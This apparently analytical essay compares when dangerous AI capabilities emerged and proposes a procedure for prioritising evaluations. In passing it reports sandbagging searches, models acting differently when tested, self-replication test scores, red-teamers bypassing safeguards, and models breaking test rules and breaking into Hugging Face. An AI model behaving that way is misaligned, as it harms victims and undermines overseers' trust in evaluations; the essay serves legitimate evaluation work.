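OpenAI raised cybersecurity to Medium in February 2025, but progress towards High wasn't obvious that summer. In July, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on hacking challenges. The models OpenAI tested could break into a simulated online retailer only when OpenAI supplied part of the code; a rough plan of the attack wasn't enough.

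In November 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still below its High threshold for cybersecurity but that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. About eleven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was more cautious in the model's system card, where it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

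The evidence for Critical was much stronger. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and rated the model Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

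Cybersecurity therefore went from High to Critical in seven months, while biology was still at High after sixteen. An evaluator who stopped paying attention to cybersecurity because biology reached High first would have missed the faster increase in risk level.

### Autonomy, AI research and persuasion

Autonomy was the first rating to rise, when OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium at the end of January 2025. That April, OpenAI replaced the category with a narrower one, AI self-improvement, so later ratings aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. It rated o3 and o4-mini below High in the new category, and GPT-5.3-Codex was still below High in February 2026. On 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating, while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).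 An earlier model that OpenAI didn't release may have reached High before then.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also provides evidence on autonomy. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. On 11 tests of skills needed for self-replication, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. These models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI judged them unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

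AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that underperformed on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, though a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search could have missed a model that hid its intentions.

Persuasion has no later rating because OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, when it was still rated Medium. AISI kept measuring it in large experiments where people talked to models about political issues. Larger models changed people's views more, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, so a small open model could rival a much larger one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

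The effect on ordinary users was less alarming. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot had almost the same knowledge afterward as people who used web search. But a chatbot that answers questions isn't necessarily designed to persuade, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate propaganda.

### Which capability came first?

OpenAI's ratings alone support two opposite orders in which the capabilities appeared, depending on what counts as appearing. If a capability counts as appearing when its rating first rises above its December 2024 level, the order is autonomy, cybersecurity, then biology. If its rating must reach High, the order is biology, cybersecurity, then AI self-improvement.

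| Measure | Order |
| --- | --- |
| Test scores | Biology (2024), then cybersecurity and autonomy (both 2025); no comparable line for persuasion |
| OpenAI's rating rises at all | Autonomy (January 2025), cybersecurity (February 2025), biology (July 2025) |
| OpenAI's rating reaches High | Biology (July 2025), cybersecurity (February 2026), AI self-improvement (November 2026) |
| Measured effect on people | Persuasion and written biology work (both by 2025); no clear effect yet on practical biology |
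| Real incidents | Persuasion (by April 2025), cybersecurity (November 2025), autonomy (July 2026); no known case for biology |

Biology ranks first on test scores because AISI saw a model beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024. No model completed an expert-level hacking task until 2025. AISI's results have no expert baseline for autonomy, so its rank is a rough judgement based on models' progress on hour-long tasks. The biology result came before our evaluator started in December 2024, but AISI hadn't yet published these results.

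Ranking the capabilities by measured uplift is harder. Novices wrote better virus-recovery protocols with a model, but the larger laboratory trial found no significant improvement in practical work. AISI reports that novices in its studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That is only weak evidence of uplift, because the heavier users may have been more determined. The persuasion experiments show that models change people's views, but not that they do it better than human campaigners with existing tools. AISI's report has no equivalent trial for hackers, and uplift doesn't really apply to a system acting by itself.

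The incidents in the table also differ in kind. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it was already disrupting influence operations that misused its products, according to a statement quoted in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). But an influence operation can exist without persuading many people. The cybersecurity entry is the spying campaign that Anthropic reported, and the autonomy entry is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during a test. There seems to be no public case of a biological attack that depended on a language model. The safeguards may be part of the reason, so biology's last place here doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

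### How well did the methods do?

Two areas out of four can be chosen in six ways, and five of the six pairs come first by at least one measure in the table:

- CBRN and cybersecurity were the first two to reach High.
- Cybersecurity and autonomy were the first two ratings to rise.
- CBRN and persuasion had the earliest measured effects on people.
- Persuasion and cybersecurity were involved in the earliest incidents.
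- CBRN and autonomy tie for the earliest high test scores.

Only autonomy and persuasion never win together. Almost any method could therefore claim success if its supporters chose the measure afterwards.

The survey's order matched the order in which OpenAI's ratings rose, but not the order in which they reached High. Correcting for the different thresholds puts CBRN and persuasion in the top two, but OpenAI never rated persuasion again.

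The expected-harm method looks best if the test is which capabilities reached High, but the comparison is partly circular. OpenAI and Anthropic added biology safeguards without waiting for definitive evidence because the possible harm was so large, and a method that also weighs severity will naturally match their decisions. If both companies had waited, biology might have reached High after cybersecurity.

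The value-of-information argument gave a good reason to test CBRN while developers were undecided about using stronger safeguards, but by summer 2025 both companies had chosen to use them despite inconclusive tests. After that, testing whether a model crossed the High threshold was less likely to change anything, and testing the safeguards became more useful. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort varied greatly. An expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on a wide range of biological requests for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

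An evaluator following this argument would also have chosen to test persuasion for the next release, but four months later OpenAI changed the rule that made persuasion matter. An expensive persuasion test built only to inform OpenAI's ratings would then have lost most of its value, though a government might still have wanted the result.

Both of the scan's candidates turned out to matter. Models broke the rules of their own tests in 2026, with real victims. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. But it is easy to pick the right signals from 2024 in hindsight. A real scan would have produced perhaps a dozen other candidates that did not matter.

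Tasking rules would have been most useful to an evaluator that chose badly. If it had followed the survey and put CBRN last, OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning about biology in February 2025 would have given it a reason to move CBRN up nearly five months before the High rating. OpenAI's November 2025 statement about hacking gave a similar warning, with less notice. Both warnings were free and came before the safeguards, but they aren't independent evidence, because the same company wrote the forecasts and later decided that the threshold might have been crossed.

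These results don't show which method is best, because even with a measure agreed in advance, a random choice of two areas would be exactly right one time in six. A method would have only a 3% chance of getting two unrelated decisions right by luck, but nobody appears to have recorded how any method did over a series of decisions.

### A proposed procedure

The methods answer different questions, so an evaluator can use them together. The following procedure is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

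1. **Use the same bar for every threat.** Write down the level of capability at which somebody has promised to act, and compare all the threats at that level. In December 2024 this would have been High for all four areas.
2. **Ask what a result would change.** Find out from the developer, and from any government involved, which safeguards are ready and which result would alter their plans. If they will add a safeguard whatever the test shows, consider testing the safeguard instead.
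3. **Estimate the chance of crossing the bar.** Start with the trend in test results, then look at forecasts. Cover every model on which the test is likely to be useful, and give a range.
4. **Multiply by the harm the model would add.** Use the result to sort the threats into broad groups, not to rank them one by one.
5. **Order the top group by value for time.** Divide the likely value of each test by the person-weeks it needs, after allowing for what other teams have already done.
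6. **Run a short test of everything first.** Use the results to revise the order before starting anything expensive.
7. **Keep some staff time in reserve.** A quarter is a reasonable starting point. Release it if a short test gives a surprising result, or near the end if nothing urgent has come up.
8. **Choose a warning sign for each threat that misses out.** Agree in advance who checks it and how the team will respond.
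9. **Scan for new threats every few months.** Add a new idea to the short tests only if someone can describe a credible path to severe harm.
10. **Record the order and how to judge it.** Before testing begins, write down the reasons for each choice and the measure that will decide, a year later, whether the order was any good.

An evaluator with 12 person-weeks in December 2024 would have spent two on short tests of all four areas. CBRN and cybersecurity would probably have ranked highest, and agent tasks for both would have taken another four. The evaluator could then have spent three on red teaming whichever looked closer to High, and kept three in reserve. When OpenAI warned about biology in February, the evaluator could have spent whatever was left of the reserve on biology.

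This plan fits what happened rather well, as expected, because the procedure was written in 2026 with the benefit of hindsight. A fairer trial would be for an evaluator to write down its usual order and the procedure's order before its next round of tests, then compare the two using the measure it chose in step 10.
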